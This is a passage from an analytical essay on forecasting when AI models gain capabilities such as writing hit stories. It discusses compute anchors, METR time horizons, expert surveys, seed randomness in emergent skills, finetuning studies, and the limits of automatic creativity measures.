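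In 2020 the largest training run used about 10^23 operations, so reaching the medium anchor of 3 × 10^34 takes a 300-billion-fold increase. At a constant 3.6-fold a year that takes until about 2041, and at 10.7-fold until about 2031. Cotra's own date was later because she expected growth to slow. Her forecast of algorithmic progress relied mainly on one study of image recognition, and she had written that she spent less time on this component than on any other. A forecaster who used the same anchors and the later growth rates would have got a much earlier date, so the choice between brain and genome anchors mattered less than she might have expected.

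Brain anchors give one date for a very general system, and don't help predict when a model will acquire a particular skill. Nearly every adult's brain has done a similar amount of computing by the age of 32, but almost no adults have written a hit story, so the amount of computing doesn't explain why a few have.

### Trends in the length of tasks

Most trend forecasts now use the time horizon, a measure from METR. To calculate it, METR first estimates how long each task in a collection takes a human expert. It then has a model attempt the tasks and fits a curve to its success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a logistic curve, which for a task of length t can be written as

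$$\text{success rate} = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{b}}$$

Here h is the 50% time horizon and b sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. With h at two hours and b at 1, the model succeeds on 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour ones. Task length is the time a human takes, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for two hours.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure. It estimated the horizon of OpenAI's o3 model at about 110 minutes and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. Later estimates of the doubling time are shorter. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report in The Information that it is now about 3.6 months and that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take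 a person about a working week.

Such long horizons are hard to measure, and METR warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable for its earlier collection. Only 31 of that collection's 228 tasks took eight hours or more, and none took over 30 (METR, 2026). If a model solves most of the 31, its success rate never falls to 50% within the data, so the horizon has to be estimated by extending the fitted curve to 50%. A few lucky successes can change that estimate a lot. METR (2026) puts the usual error at a factor of about two in each direction, and more for models near the limit of the collection.

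The shape of the curve adds another error. Failures on very easy tasks flatten the logistic fit, so it overstates the 50% horizon and understates the 80% horizon. METR (2026) found that other reasonable curves lower the 50% horizon of recent models by up to 35% and raise the 80% horizon by up to 100%. The 80% horizon matters more to someone who needs a reliable model, and it is the less certain of the two.

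In November 2026 METR published an update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new collection includes much longer tasks, so the 16-hour limit METR set for the old collection need not apply. But people have not necessarily done the longest new tasks from start to finish, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes their lengths as estimates.

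### What a time horizon can date

Forecasters can use the trend to estimate when a model will acquire a capability if they know how long the task takes a person and can check the result. Suppose the horizon is 40 hours in November 2026 and the task takes a programmer a working year of 2,000 hours. The horizon has to grow 50-fold, which is about 5.6 doublings. If each doubling takes 3.6 months, the forecast is mid-2028, and if it takes seven months, the forecast is early 2030. Doubling or halving the starting value moves the mid-2028 date by only 3.6 months, so an error in the growth rate matters more than an error in the starting value.

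The date also applies only to the kind of task in the collection. METR found that horizons for mathematics were similar to those for software, while horizons for tasks that involve looking at a computer screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. At 3.6 months per doubling, a model would take another 19 to 24 months to close that gap. Even within software, the trend may not carry over to ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam cites data on how OpenAI's staff use its models. He writes that the horizon at an 80% success rate on their real research tasks grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than such extrapolations imply. His explanation is that the benchmarks rely on tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong, and so leave out much of what makes real work difficult. If he is right, the trend gives dates that are too early for most jobs.

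METR's update included some tasks without a clear right answer. Models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Both results are for models of late 2026, and there is no earlier series of such scores to draw a trend from.

The time horizon uses how long a task takes people as a measure of its difficulty. This doesn't work for short stories, because a writer may spend the same 100 hours on a hit and on a story that nobody remembers. Price can also be a poor measure of difficulty. When OpenAI tested models on freelance programming jobs, the fee for a job didn't predict whether a model could do it.

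Counting the failures as well doesn't fix the method. If a writer spends 100 hours on each story and one in 10,000 becomes a hit, a hit takes a million hours of work. Going from 40 hours to a million takes 14.6 doublings, which at 3.6 months each gives a forecast of spring 2031. That date means nothing, because the million hours consist of thousands of separate attempts, and a long horizon doesn't make a model better at any one of them.

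### Asking experts

Researchers can estimate when a capability will arrive even without a measure of progress to extrapolate, and Katja Grace and colleagues have surveyed them several times. Their first survey, in 2016, asked researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences when AI would be able to do various tasks. The combined forecast gave AI a 50% chance of being able to write a novel or short story good enough for the New York Times best-seller list by 2049, and a 50% chance of being able to compose a song good enough for the American Top 40 by about 2027.

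The respondents did not have to explain how they arrived at these dates, and some of their other dates were wrong by years. For example, they expected AI to write good high-school essays by 2026, but students were handing in essays by ChatGPT in the winter of 2022, so the ten-year forecast was off by about three years. In 2023, a survey by the same group put a 50% chance of machines outperforming people at every task at 2047, 13 years earlier than its survey of the year before. The experts had seen new models and sensibly revised their opinions, though the tasks had not changed. This suggests that such dates mostly reflect how impressive current models seem.

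A best-seller is also a much weaker standard than Joubert's. One book on the list would meet it, and a famous name or a large advertising budget can put a book there. The researchers wanted a milestone that people could recognise, and a best-seller is a good choice for that, but a forecast of 2049 for one best-seller gives no date for a hit every year.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies the accuracy of forecasts, asked a panel of experts about three scenarios for AI in 2030. In the fastest, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, finishes years of research in days or weeks, and develops new cures for cancer. The institute reported that the average expert gave this scenario a 23% chance. Critics objected that the question had actually asked what share of the panel would, in 2030, choose each scenario as the best description of progress by then.

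The two figures can differ a lot. An expert who is certain that 2030 will be a borderline case, with a quarter of the panel choosing the fastest scenario, would answer 25% while thinking it unlikely that most colleagues will choose it. An expert who expects a unanimous vote, and sees a 25% chance that it will be for the fastest scenario, would give the same answer. The figure is even less informative about novels, because the scenario combines them with research and medicine. A panellist who expected prize-worthy novels by 2028 but no cures before 2040 could not have reported this.

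## What decides when a capability arrives

Most methods described so far assume that a capability arrives at a certain scale or loss, which a forecaster with enough evidence could find. Some researchers doubt this, because models that differ only in their random seed can end up with different skills. Other research suggests that changing the training recipe can improve a skill more than a large increase in size can. If either is true, no single number of parameters or operations marks the point where a capability arrives.

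### Hundreds of runs at each size

Graphs of capability against scale usually have one run at each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds of small transformers at each size, using 250 seeds for a counting task and 200 for addition. In the counting task, the model gets two numbers, such as 5 and 9, and writes every number from one to the other. The test problems were longer than any in training (length 60 versus at most 30 for counting, and 40 versus at most 35 for addition), so a model could pass only by learning a procedure that works beyond the lengths it had seen.

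At many sizes, the addition models fell into two groups, one that solved many of the long sums and one that solved almost none. As the models grew, the share of runs that reached at least 20% accuracy rose gradually, and so did the average accuracy of those runs. But the most common result jumped from failure to success at one size. A researcher who trains one model per size will probably see the most common result each time, and their graph will show a jump.

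On the counting task, Zhao and colleagues also plotted the graph a researcher would get from a single seed. With the same data and settings, seed 93 gave a sudden jump and seed 205 gave a nearly straight line. The same seed number produces unrelated starting points at different model sizes, so each graph is a series of separate random draws.

Schaeffer and colleagues argued that all-or-nothing scoring creates many jumps in capability. To check this, Zhao and colleagues rescored each answer by the highest loss among its tokens, which changes smoothly as the model's probabilities change. The addition runs still formed two groups.

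The smallest models that learned addition had either three layers with eight attention heads each or six layers with two heads each. Zhao and colleagues call these sizes the minimum capacity for the task. Most runs at those sizes still failed, and only larger models usually succeeded. On the counting task, one-layer models were almost perfect at the lengths they had trained on but never succeeded on longer problems, however wide they were. Widening a layer adds parameters, so the minimum could not have been found from parameter count alone.

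The chance of success doesn't always grow with size. When Zhao and colleagues widened four-layer counting models, average accuracy first fell and then recovered. Successful runs kept improving as the models got wider, but over part of that range fewer runs succeeded.

### Restarting a real language model

Training hundreds of full language models would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues made 80 copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B, an open model with about 500 million parameters, and replaced the last attention layer and the output layer of each copy with random values. They then continued training each copy on a mix of news text and MMLU exam questions.

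| Exam questions in the mix | Scores of the 80 copies |
|---|---|
| 5% | most near 0% |
| 10% | one group near 0%, another at 25% or more |
| over 20% | all around or above 25% |

Guessing gives 25%, so a model near 0% was not producing valid answers. The skill that arrived or failed to arrive was therefore mainly the ability to answer in the right format. The copies with 1.5 billion parameters and 10% exam questions all scored around or above 25%. Increasing the share of exam questions had much the same effect as increasing the model's size.

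At 10%, the copies also split into groups by their loss on the exam questions, but their loss on the training text formed one smooth cluster. Two runs can therefore have almost the same overall loss even though only one has the skill. The restarts are a weaker test than independent runs because every copy kept the other layers of a model that could already answer exam questions.

An experiment on English grammar used models trained from scratch, with 80 seeds for each setting. The models had to turn statements into questions. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the right answer is "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?", but a model that moves the first auxiliary verb writes "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" The questions in the training data fitted both this rule and the correct one. Models with three layers scored around 70%, so they followed neither rule consistently.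 Most models with six layers scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they consistently followed the wrong rule. The added layers made the models more consistent, and the seed determined which rule they followed.

### Arrival times in the Pythia models

Chance also affects when a skill appears during training. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Vatsal Baherwani and colleagues examined Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds at each size. In one test, a model sees the numbers 1 to 9, then 1 to 8, and has to continue with 9. All ten models with 160 million parameters and all ten with 410 million learned this, but some of the smaller ones never did. The training step at which models learned it varied from seed to seed, and larger models learned it earlier on average.

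Ten successes out of ten don't prove that success is certain. If each run had only a 74% chance, all ten would still succeed about one time in twenty.

The probability a model assigned to the right answer usually jumped between one checkpoint and the next. When Baherwani and colleagues inserted the later checkpoint's attention patterns into the earlier one, patterns from 16 heads were enough to recover most of the gain. They suggest that each head has a separate chance of learning a useful pattern, so a model with more heads is more likely to learn one. This would explain why larger models succeed more often.

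Experiments on artificial tasks show that a developer can make a model more likely to learn a skill without adding parameters. On one task, a transformer made no progress in 10,000 steps when the sequences were long, but learned almost at once when researchers biased its attention towards the right positions. On another, an architecture called MLP-Mixer learned about ten times faster than a transformer. But it did worse than a transformer on the first task, so the best architecture depends on the skill.

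These results concern elementary skills in models with fewer than a billion parameters. Each Pythia test also used only one example, and models learned different examples of the same task at different steps, so the training step measured for copying applies only to the example tested.

### Forecasting a probability

If chance matters this much, a forecaster should give the probability of success at each scale. Suppose, for illustration, that a skill appears in 10% of small models, 50% of medium ones and 90% of large ones, and that a team trains one model of each size. The team could see any of these results:

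| Result of the three runs | Probability |
|---|---|
| Only the large model succeeds | 40.5% |
| The medium and large models succeed | 40.5% |
| All three succeed | 4.5% |
| None succeeds | 4.5% |
| A smaller model succeeds and a larger one fails | 10% |

Two teams could run the same experiment correctly and publish different thresholds. One team in ten would find a larger model failing where a smaller one had succeeded, and might look for an explanation even though the result was due to chance.

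A forecaster also needs to say how well a successful model will do. If 60% of runs succeed and score 90%, and the rest score 5%, the average is 56%, but no model scores close to that. Someone deciding whether to rely on the model would learn more from the two scores and the odds than from the average.

A forecaster could estimate these probabilities by training many small models and extending the trend in the share that succeed. This is affordable for small models, but it has the same weakness as extending a test score, since every seed fails below the minimum capacity. The developer of one large model cannot check a 60% forecast, because the run will either succeed or fail. The developer could check many forecasts together by seeing whether about 60 of every 100 skills given a 60% chance arrived. During the run, warning signs such as Howe's could make the forecast more precise.

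### How each side reads the randomness

Researchers who think scale unlocks capabilities can point to the minimum capacity, below which no seed worked and above which some suddenly did. Zhao and colleagues accept this but argue that the minimum may be far below the size at which published graphs show a jump. If a graph has only one run per size, a jump at 100 billion parameters doesn't show that 10 billion were too few.

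The share of successful runs mostly changed gradually, so those who see smooth progress beneath the jumps can argue that this share may be the smooth quantity a forecaster needs. Zhao and colleagues reply that it describes a population of models, while each model either has the skill or doesn't. They add that the split remained even with a continuous measure such as loss.

Making a model larger doesn't always remove the effect of chance. In counting, the failing group disappeared among the largest models, but some addition runs failed at every size. Forecasts of new capabilities also concern models near the threshold, where chance matters most. Chance could have affected the loss thresholds that Du and colleagues found, too, since they used one long run at each of three sizes. Nobody has trained a frontier model hundreds of times, so the size of the effect of chance at that scale is unknown.

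### The same model before and after finetuning

The best evidence on how the training recipe affects creative writing comes from an experiment with expert readers. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) recruited 28 writers from leading American master of fine arts (MFA) programmes in creative writing to imitate 50 famous authors, including Han Kang, Margaret Atwood and Salman Rushdie. Three writers imitated each author. They earned $75 for each passage of up to 450 words and had no time limit. Each writer received 20 samples of the author's work, a description of the style, and a plot summary for the passage.

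GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions. This gave 150 pairs, each with one passage by a person and one by a model. In the second part of the experiment, the researchers chose 30 living authors and finetuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each one's books. They cut the books into passages of 250 to 650 words, had GPT-4o summarise each passage, and trained the model to write the passage from its summary. They excluded from training the original passages that the human writers were asked to imitate. Each finetuned model wrote one passage, which the researchers paired with the three human ones, giving 90 pairs.

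The judges were the same 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated readers from the United States and Britain. They chose the better-written passage in each pair without knowing who or what had written either one. In a separate task, they also saw the original and chose the passage closer to the author's style. They made 10,920 judgements in total. In this table, a value above 1 means readers preferred the model's passage, and the brackets give 95% ranges.

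| Readers and question | Prompted models | Finetuned GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, style | 0.16 (0.08–0.29) | 8.16 (4.69–14.2) |
| Experts, quality | 0.13 (0.06–0.28) | 1.87 (1.16–3.02) |
| General readers, style | 1.06 (0.90–1.25) | 16.65 (13.03–21.28) |
| General readers, quality | 1.82 (1.53–2.15) | 5.42 (4.41–6.66) |

These are odds ratios, which look more dramatic than the preferences behind them. Each one divides the odds that a reader picks the model's passage by the odds that a reader picks the human one. If readers pick the model's passage with probability p, the ratio is

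$$\text{odds ratio} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^2$$

An odds ratio of 8.16 therefore means that experts chose the model's passage 74% of the time. On quality, they chose it about 27% of the time before finetuning and 58% after. Among general readers, the share who chose the model on quality rose from about 57% with prompting to 70% after finetuning. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), a companion paper, gives one result per pair for each group of readers. By that count, experts preferred the human passage on quality in 82.7% of pairs before finetuning and about 38% after.

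Neither model size nor the amount of extra training can explain the reversal. Finetuning doesn't add parameters, and its median cost per author was $81, which buys about three million tokens of training at the price the researchers paid. Chinchilla's pre-training used roughly 450,000 times as many. Results were no better for authors with more books, although the finetuning data ranged from two books by Tony Tulathimutte to 22 by Haruki Murakami.

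The two halves of the table are not perfectly comparable, because the first covers three models and 50 authors and the second covers one model and 30 authors. Chakrabarty and colleagues therefore also compared the results author by author. Finetuning improved the models' results on style for 29 of the 30 authors and on quality for 24, with median gains of 34 and 13 percentage points.

GPT-4o corrected errors and inconsistencies in the finetuned passages before anyone read them, and the researchers generated a new passage if the first left out part of the summary. There were only 30 finetuned passages. The human writers were imitating someone else's voice, which may not be what they do best, and the summaries supplied the plot for everyone. The result therefore applies to short passages with a given plot and doesn't cover the ability to invent a story. General readers also agreed with one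 another so little that their votes would make a noisy score.

Size may still matter, because the researchers finetuned only GPT-4o, which was already very capable and whose size OpenAI has not published. A much smaller model given the same finetuning might have lost to the human writers.

### How the recipe changes a model's prose

Finetuning seems to have worked partly by removing habits that readers recognised. The AI detector Pangram classified 97% of the prompted passages as machine-written but only 3% of the finetuned ones. Experts tended to reject prompted passages that scored high on the detector, and cliché density accounted for about 16% of that link. After finetuning, cliché density accounted for almost none of it.

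Some of these habits may come from post-training, the stage after pre-training when developers teach a model to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) had two open families of 7-billion-parameter models write short stories at successive steps of this stage. The stories became more predictable at each step. Their surprise per token, measured by a model from the other family, was 7 to 9% lower after post-training for one family and 24 to 25% lower for the other. If post-training hides some of a model's ability to write, a test of the finished model underestimates what a different recipe would bring out of the same parameters.

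The mix of finetuning data matters too. *COIG-Writer* (2025), which presents a collection of Chinese creative writing with notes on the thinking behind it, found that the creative examples helped only when mixed with about 12 times as many general ones. That mix raised the share of comparisons the model won in Chinese by 25.5 percentage points. In English, models finetuned on the same data won only 24 to 46% of comparisons.

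### Newer models with less compute

Commercial models show the same problem on a larger scale. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), OpenAI probably used less compute to train GPT-5 than it used for GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 was better at many tasks, including programming and search. Earlier models in the series had each used far more compute than the one before.

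Epoch AI's explanation is that training methods changed. Until 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. New methods for training reasoning models then made post-training so effective that developers could get the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute. Epoch AI illustrates this with a pre-training budget that falls from $200 million to $20 million while post-training stays at $2 million. The tenfold figure is a rough estimate from limited data and depends on the benchmark.

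These numbers cover only the final training run. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably used more compute on GPT-5 in total, because OpenAI ran more experiments. In 2025, Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5. The definition of training compute is also uncertain. If a large model generates training text for a small one, a forecaster has to decide whether to count the large model's training compute in the small model's total.

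Scale still had some predictive value. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, a blog post by tmychow, used Meta's eight text-only Llama 3 models, which range from 1 to 405 billion parameters and came out within eight months, to estimate how benchmark scores rise with compute. GPT-4.5's scores matched or beat that trend, assuming, as tmychow did, that it had ten times GPT-4's pre-training compute. The trend would not have predicted GPT-5's scores, because OpenAI had changed the training recipe.

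Changing the training recipe can also make a skill worse. Users complained that GPT-5.2's writing was "unwieldy" and "hard to read" compared with GPT-4.5's. According to Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality*, OpenAI's chief executive agreed and said the company had prioritized programming and reasoning. A forecaster in early 2025 who expected each new model to write better than the last would have been wrong, at least in these users' opinion.

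### What a forecast has to specify

A complete forecast names the recipe and gives a probability, as well as a number of parameters or operations. For example: "A model with 70 billion parameters, finetuned on one author's books, has a 60% chance of being preferred by experts." Scale can still be a good guide if the recipe stays fixed and the forecaster has results from many seeds. But a forecast for a model two years away has to cover recipes that nobody has invented yet, and those can be more uncertain than scale.

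A model size might still be a lower limit if smaller models fail with every seed. That limit would also depend on the recipe, since a different architecture or data mix could make a pattern easier to find and let a smaller model succeed.

For creative writing, researchers could separate the effects of scale and recipe by varying both in one experiment. They could use an open model family at four sizes, from 1 to 70 billion parameters, with all models pre-trained on the same text and none trained on a larger model's output. At each size they would compare two recipes, ordinary post-training with a detailed prompt and finetuning on one author's books. They would repeat the post-training or finetuning with five seeds and ask each model for passages in the style of 30 authors. Expert readers would compare these with passages written by people, as in the study by Chakrabarty and colleagues.

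| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Both recipes improve with size at about the same rate | Scale can be used for forecasts once the recipe is known |
| Small finetuned models beat large prompted ones | The recipe matters more than size over this range |
| Finetuning helps only above a certain size | The recipe needs a minimum capacity |
| Seeds split into good and bad writers | Forecasts have to be probabilities |

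Three expert judgements for each of 1,200 passages make 3,600 judgements, which would cost $27,000 at the rate Chakrabarty and colleagues paid for judging quality. Each combination of size and recipe would have 450 judgements, enough to measure a preference to within about five percentage points if the judgements were independent. A single seed would have only 90, so the experiment would detect only large differences between seeds.

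Repeating the pre-training of the larger models would cost far more, so the experiment would probably understate the role of chance. It would also have the same main limitation as the original, because every writer learns from the summaries what should happen. To learn anything about hits, the researchers would have to let the models choose their own subjects.

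## Can a forecast of creative success be checked

If researchers let models choose their own subjects, they would have to decide which of the resulting stories succeeded. Every indirect predictor described so far depends on an agreed way to score a model's outputs. OpenAI could check its programming forecast because unit tests score each answer in seconds, and Howe could check an alarm because a program measures copying. Researchers disagree about whether stories can be scored in a similar way. Optimists point to reader votes, expert panels and automatic scores, some of which already rise with model size. Sceptics reply that these measures conflict, and that a hit depends on what the public does after publication as well as on the text.

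The dispute is harder to settle because "creative success" can mean text that ordinary readers rate highly, text that experts rate highly, or work that becomes a hit, which is what Joubert asked about. Before finetuning, the models in Chakrabarty and colleagues' experiment won on quality more often than not with general readers but lost heavily with experts. A story can also please both groups without becoming a hit.

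### Eight audiences for the same songs

Nobody can rerun history to see whether a hit would succeed again, but Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) came close in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* by releasing the same songs to several separate audiences. On their website, 14,341 people, mostly young Americans, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate each from one to five stars, and download any they liked for free.

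The website put one visitor in five into an independent group, who saw only the names of the bands and songs. It divided the others among eight "worlds", where they also saw how many earlier visitors to their world had downloaded each song. Every song began with no downloads. Salganik and colleagues ran the experiment twice, with about 7,000 people each time. The first run showed the songs in a grid in random order. The second showed them in a single column with the most downloaded at the top, which made others' choices hard to miss.

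A song's share of downloads in the independent group served as the measure of its quality, meaning how much this public likes it when nobody knows what other people chose. The unpredictability of a song was the average difference between its shares in any two worlds:

$$u = \frac{1}{28}\sum_{j<k} \left|m_j - m_k\right|$$

Here m_j is the song's share of all downloads in world j, and the sum covers the 28 pairs of worlds. If a song has 2% of the downloads in one world and 6% in another, that pair adds four percentage points to the sum.

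Chance alone would produce some differences between worlds, since a world in the first run had only about 830 downloads, or 17 per song. Salganik and colleagues therefore split the independent group into random halves, each about as large as one world, and repeated this 1,000 times. Two worlds differed more than two halves did in over 99% of comparisons in the first run and over 99.9% in the second. Success was also more unequal in all eight worlds than in the independent group. Both the inequality and the differences between worlds were larger when the site ranked the songs by popularity.

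Salganik and colleagues found that quality still mattered. The best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible. The market share of the best songs was the hardest to predict, because they could either take a large part of the market or do only fairly well.

A simple model shows how copying can have this effect. Suppose two equally good songs start with one download each, and each new listener downloads one of them with a probability equal to its share of the downloads so far. After 1,000 listeners, every split of the new downloads is equally likely, from 1,000–0 to 0–1,000. There is a one in five chance that one song ends up with more than 90% of the downloads. If the listeners chose independently, each song would nearly always finish within a few percentage points of 50%. The visitors to the music site copied one another much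 less than this, but the mechanism is similar.

### The best forecast anyone could make

Salganik and colleagues concluded that experts fail to predict hits because social influence limits how predictable a market can be, "irrespective of how much skill or information one has". Even a forecaster who knows everything about a song and its audience can give only the probability that it will succeed.

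Suppose the best story of the year would become a hit in six worlds out of ten. An ideal forecaster says 60%. If we score forecasts by the squared difference from the outcome, counting a hit as 1 and a failure as 0, the ideal forecaster averages

$$0.6 \times (1-0.6)^2 + 0.4 \times (0-0.6)^2 = 0.24$$

Someone who always says 50% gets an average Brier score of 0.25, so knowing the exact probability improves the score very little for a single story with a 60% chance of success. It helps more across many stories, because the ideal forecaster can tell the one with a 60% chance from the thousands with almost none.

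The same limit applies to the writer. If no story has more than a 60% chance of being a hit, no model can have an expected hit rate above 60%, and a model that writes one story a year has at most a 0.6% chance of ten hits in ten years. A graph of hit rate against model size would flatten at that ceiling, and a forecaster who didn't know about the ceiling might attribute the flattening to the models.

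Nobody knows how accurately a story's success could be predicted at best. Salganik and colleagues expected success to be less predictable in real markets than in their experiment, because advertising, critics and friends influence people more than a download count does, and their visitors could take part only once and could not share opinions. But other features of the experiment may have made success look less predictable than it can be. The songs came from a random sample of obscure bands, and the typical visitor listened to only one. An author with a large following starts with many readers, which makes at least moderate success more likely. A story far better than all its rivals might also win in every world, but the experiment could not test this because none of the 48 songs was known to be exceptional.

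A follow-up study, *Leading the Herd Astray*, reversed the displayed popularity of songs in a market with 12,207 participants, so that unpopular songs looked popular. For most songs the false popularity became real over time, although this did not hold for the market as a whole. A developer who bought the first few thousand readers might therefore produce a hit without a better story, so any fair test has to control how stories reach their first readers.

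### Scores that rise with model size

Hits may be partly unpredictable, but forecasters could still try to predict how readers or experts will rate a model's writing. Some scores look suitable because they tend to rise with scale. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CreativityPrism*, tested 17 models on eight tasks in creative writing, logical reasoning and divergent thinking, such as listing unusual uses for a bottle. A computer program or another language model scored every answer. These are the creative-writing scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, for the families that included more than one size:

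| Family | Smallest | Middle | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.207 (7 billion parameters) | 0.338 (32 billion) | 0.385 (72 billion) |
| OLMo 2 | 0.403 (7 billion) | – | 0.424 (13 billion) |
| Llama 3 | 0.239 (8 billion) | – | 0.269 (70 billion) |
| Mistral | 0.316 (7 billion) | 0.346 (24 billion) | 0.278 (Mixtral, over 40 billion) |

Three of the four families improve with size, but Mistral's largest model, Mixtral, scored below both of the smaller ones. For Qwen, extending the line through the two smaller models, with size on a logarithmic scale, gives a decent forecast for the largest: 0.408, compared with an actual score of 0.385. The same method forecasts 0.478 for Qwen's overall creativity score, well below the actual 0.549. Size is a poor guide across families, since the OLMo model with 7 billion parameters wrote better than the Qwen model with 72 billion, according to this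 score.

Scores also improved with release date. But Hou and colleagues warn that several of their measures reward text that differs from existing text, and that newer models may have an advantage because they were trained on more recent material, possibly including the tests themselves. *LLM Review* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested a method in which three copies of a model write science fiction stories, criticise one another's drafts, and revise alone. The method raised a 3-billion-parameter model's average score from about 3.5 to 4.0 out of 5, as rated by an AI judge, and small models using it could outscore larger ones writing alone. Nine students rated stories from one small model as a check on the judge.

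### Whether the scores match human opinion

A forecast of one of these scores is useful only if the score tracks people's judgments. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) compared ratings from 115 people with seven automatic measures and with the ratings of an AI judge, Llama 3.3 70B. The people rated short stories from 1 to 5 on creativity and ten related qualities, without being told who had written them. The study used 100 stories that people had posted on Reddit and 100 by five recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

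People rated the human and machine-written stories about equally creative, at 3.16 and 3.27 respectively. The AI judge gave the human stories 4.90 and every machine-written story the maximum of 5. If a developer used this judge to track progress, creativity scores would stay at the maximum as models grew, even if readers could see large differences between the models.

The automatic measures did little better. One of them, the Creativity Index, measures how much of a text consists of phrases that don't already appear on the web, and its correlation with readers' ratings of creativity was only 0.07. Hou and colleagues included the same index in their creative-writing score, so part of that score measures something nearly unrelated to readers' ratings in the other study.

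These results are limited because Tutone and colleagues used only one AI judge and had only about 2.2 ratings per story. If two readers' ratings of the same story had a correlation of 0.3, even a perfect measure of average opinion would have a correlation of only about 0.7 with averages of so few ratings. That much noise can weaken a strong correlation, but it can't easily reduce one to 0.07. Most raters were native Italian speakers, and the stories were available in AI-generated Italian translations, which may have blurred differences in style. The human authors were Reddit users rather than professionals.

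Hou and colleagues reached a more favourable verdict on AI judges. Their test removes one annotator at a time and checks whether the judge agrees with the remaining annotators about as well as that person did. The judges passed on every subjective measure in the final set, but Hou and colleagues had already dropped measures on which people agreed too little or the judge failed. They also asked narrower questions, such as whether a story's ending works, and used different judge models. A judge that passes can replace one annotator in a small group whose members agree only moderately, but this doesn't show that it can predict the opinion of a large public.

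### What experts notice

Expert opinion is also hard to turn into a measure. In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) paid 26 professional writers to examine short expressions in passages from the *New Yorker* and in passages written by models. An expression counted as creative if the writers judged that it made sense by itself, fitted its context, and was original.

Expressions that were rare in the models' training text were more likely to be judged creative, but about 91% of the rarest quarter were not judged creative. About a quarter of the expressions that at least one writer judged creative were more common than average, such as "Even when you're here, you're not here". In passages by the two open models, rarer expressions were also less likely to fit their context, while in human prose rarity made no difference to fit. A developer who pushed a model towards rarer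 phrases would raise a novelty score but might make the writing worse.

The models showed little clear progress on this measure. The odds that an expression was creative were 0.50 times the odds for humans with OLMo (an open model with 7 billion parameters), 0.51 times with GPT-5 and 0.52 times with Claude 4.1. The GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 figures come from only five passages each, and their 95% ranges run from about 0.28 to 0.94, so there could still be a real improvement. But a forecaster with these three points would predict almost no change, even though the models differ enormously on other tests. More encouragingly, Saakyan and colleagues report that an AI judge's novelty ratings matched expert preferences on a separate collection of texts.

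Another possible measure is how improbable a text is under a language model. Sui (2026), in *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers*, gave 28 models the beginning of a professional short story and compared the writer's next sentence with the one the model wrote. The writer's sentence typically had two to four times the loss per token, meaning the model gave it a lower probability. Some gap is expected because models tend to write text they assign high probability, but Sui also found a gap using measures that correct for this.

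Scale changed the gap only in some models. These are the ratios of human to machine surprise for the OLMo 2 family on *New Yorker* stories:

| Parameters | Before instruction training | After instruction training |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 2.18 | 3.01 |
| 13 billion | 2.19 | 2.48 |
| 32 billion | 2.15 | 2.32 |

Training a model to follow instructions widened the gap, but less in larger models. A developer could extend the right-hand column to a larger model and predict a ratio close to 2.2. That would predict how surprising the prose will be, but not whether readers will like it. Sui found that more surprising sentences got slightly higher quality scores, with average correlations of 0.07 for human text and 0.11 for model text. The scores came from a model trained on experts' preferences, not from readers.

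### A smooth curve in the wrong quantity

Tutone and colleagues also measured surprise, and found a weak relationship in the opposite direction. Readers rated more surprising stories slightly lower. The table puts the main comparisons together:

| Automatic measure | Compared with | Correlation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrases absent from the web | readers' ratings of creativity | 0.07 | Tutone and colleagues |
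| Surprise to a model | readers' ratings of effectiveness | −0.23 | Tutone and colleagues |
| Surprise to a model | quality score from a trained model | 0.07 to 0.11 | Sui |
| AI judge's creativity rating | readers' ratings of creativity, human stories only | 0.23 | Tutone and colleagues |
| AI judge's surprise rating | readers' ratings of surprise, human stories only | 0.01 | Tutone and colleagues |

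The two rows for the AI judge use a rank correlation that usually gives smaller numbers than the correlation in the other rows. Even so, a forecaster who predicted next year's surprise score perfectly would not know whether a higher score was better.

Suppose a forecaster predicts an automatic measure exactly and uses it to estimate human ratings. If the correlation between the two is ρ, the typical error that remains, as a fraction of the error without the measure, is

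$$\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$$

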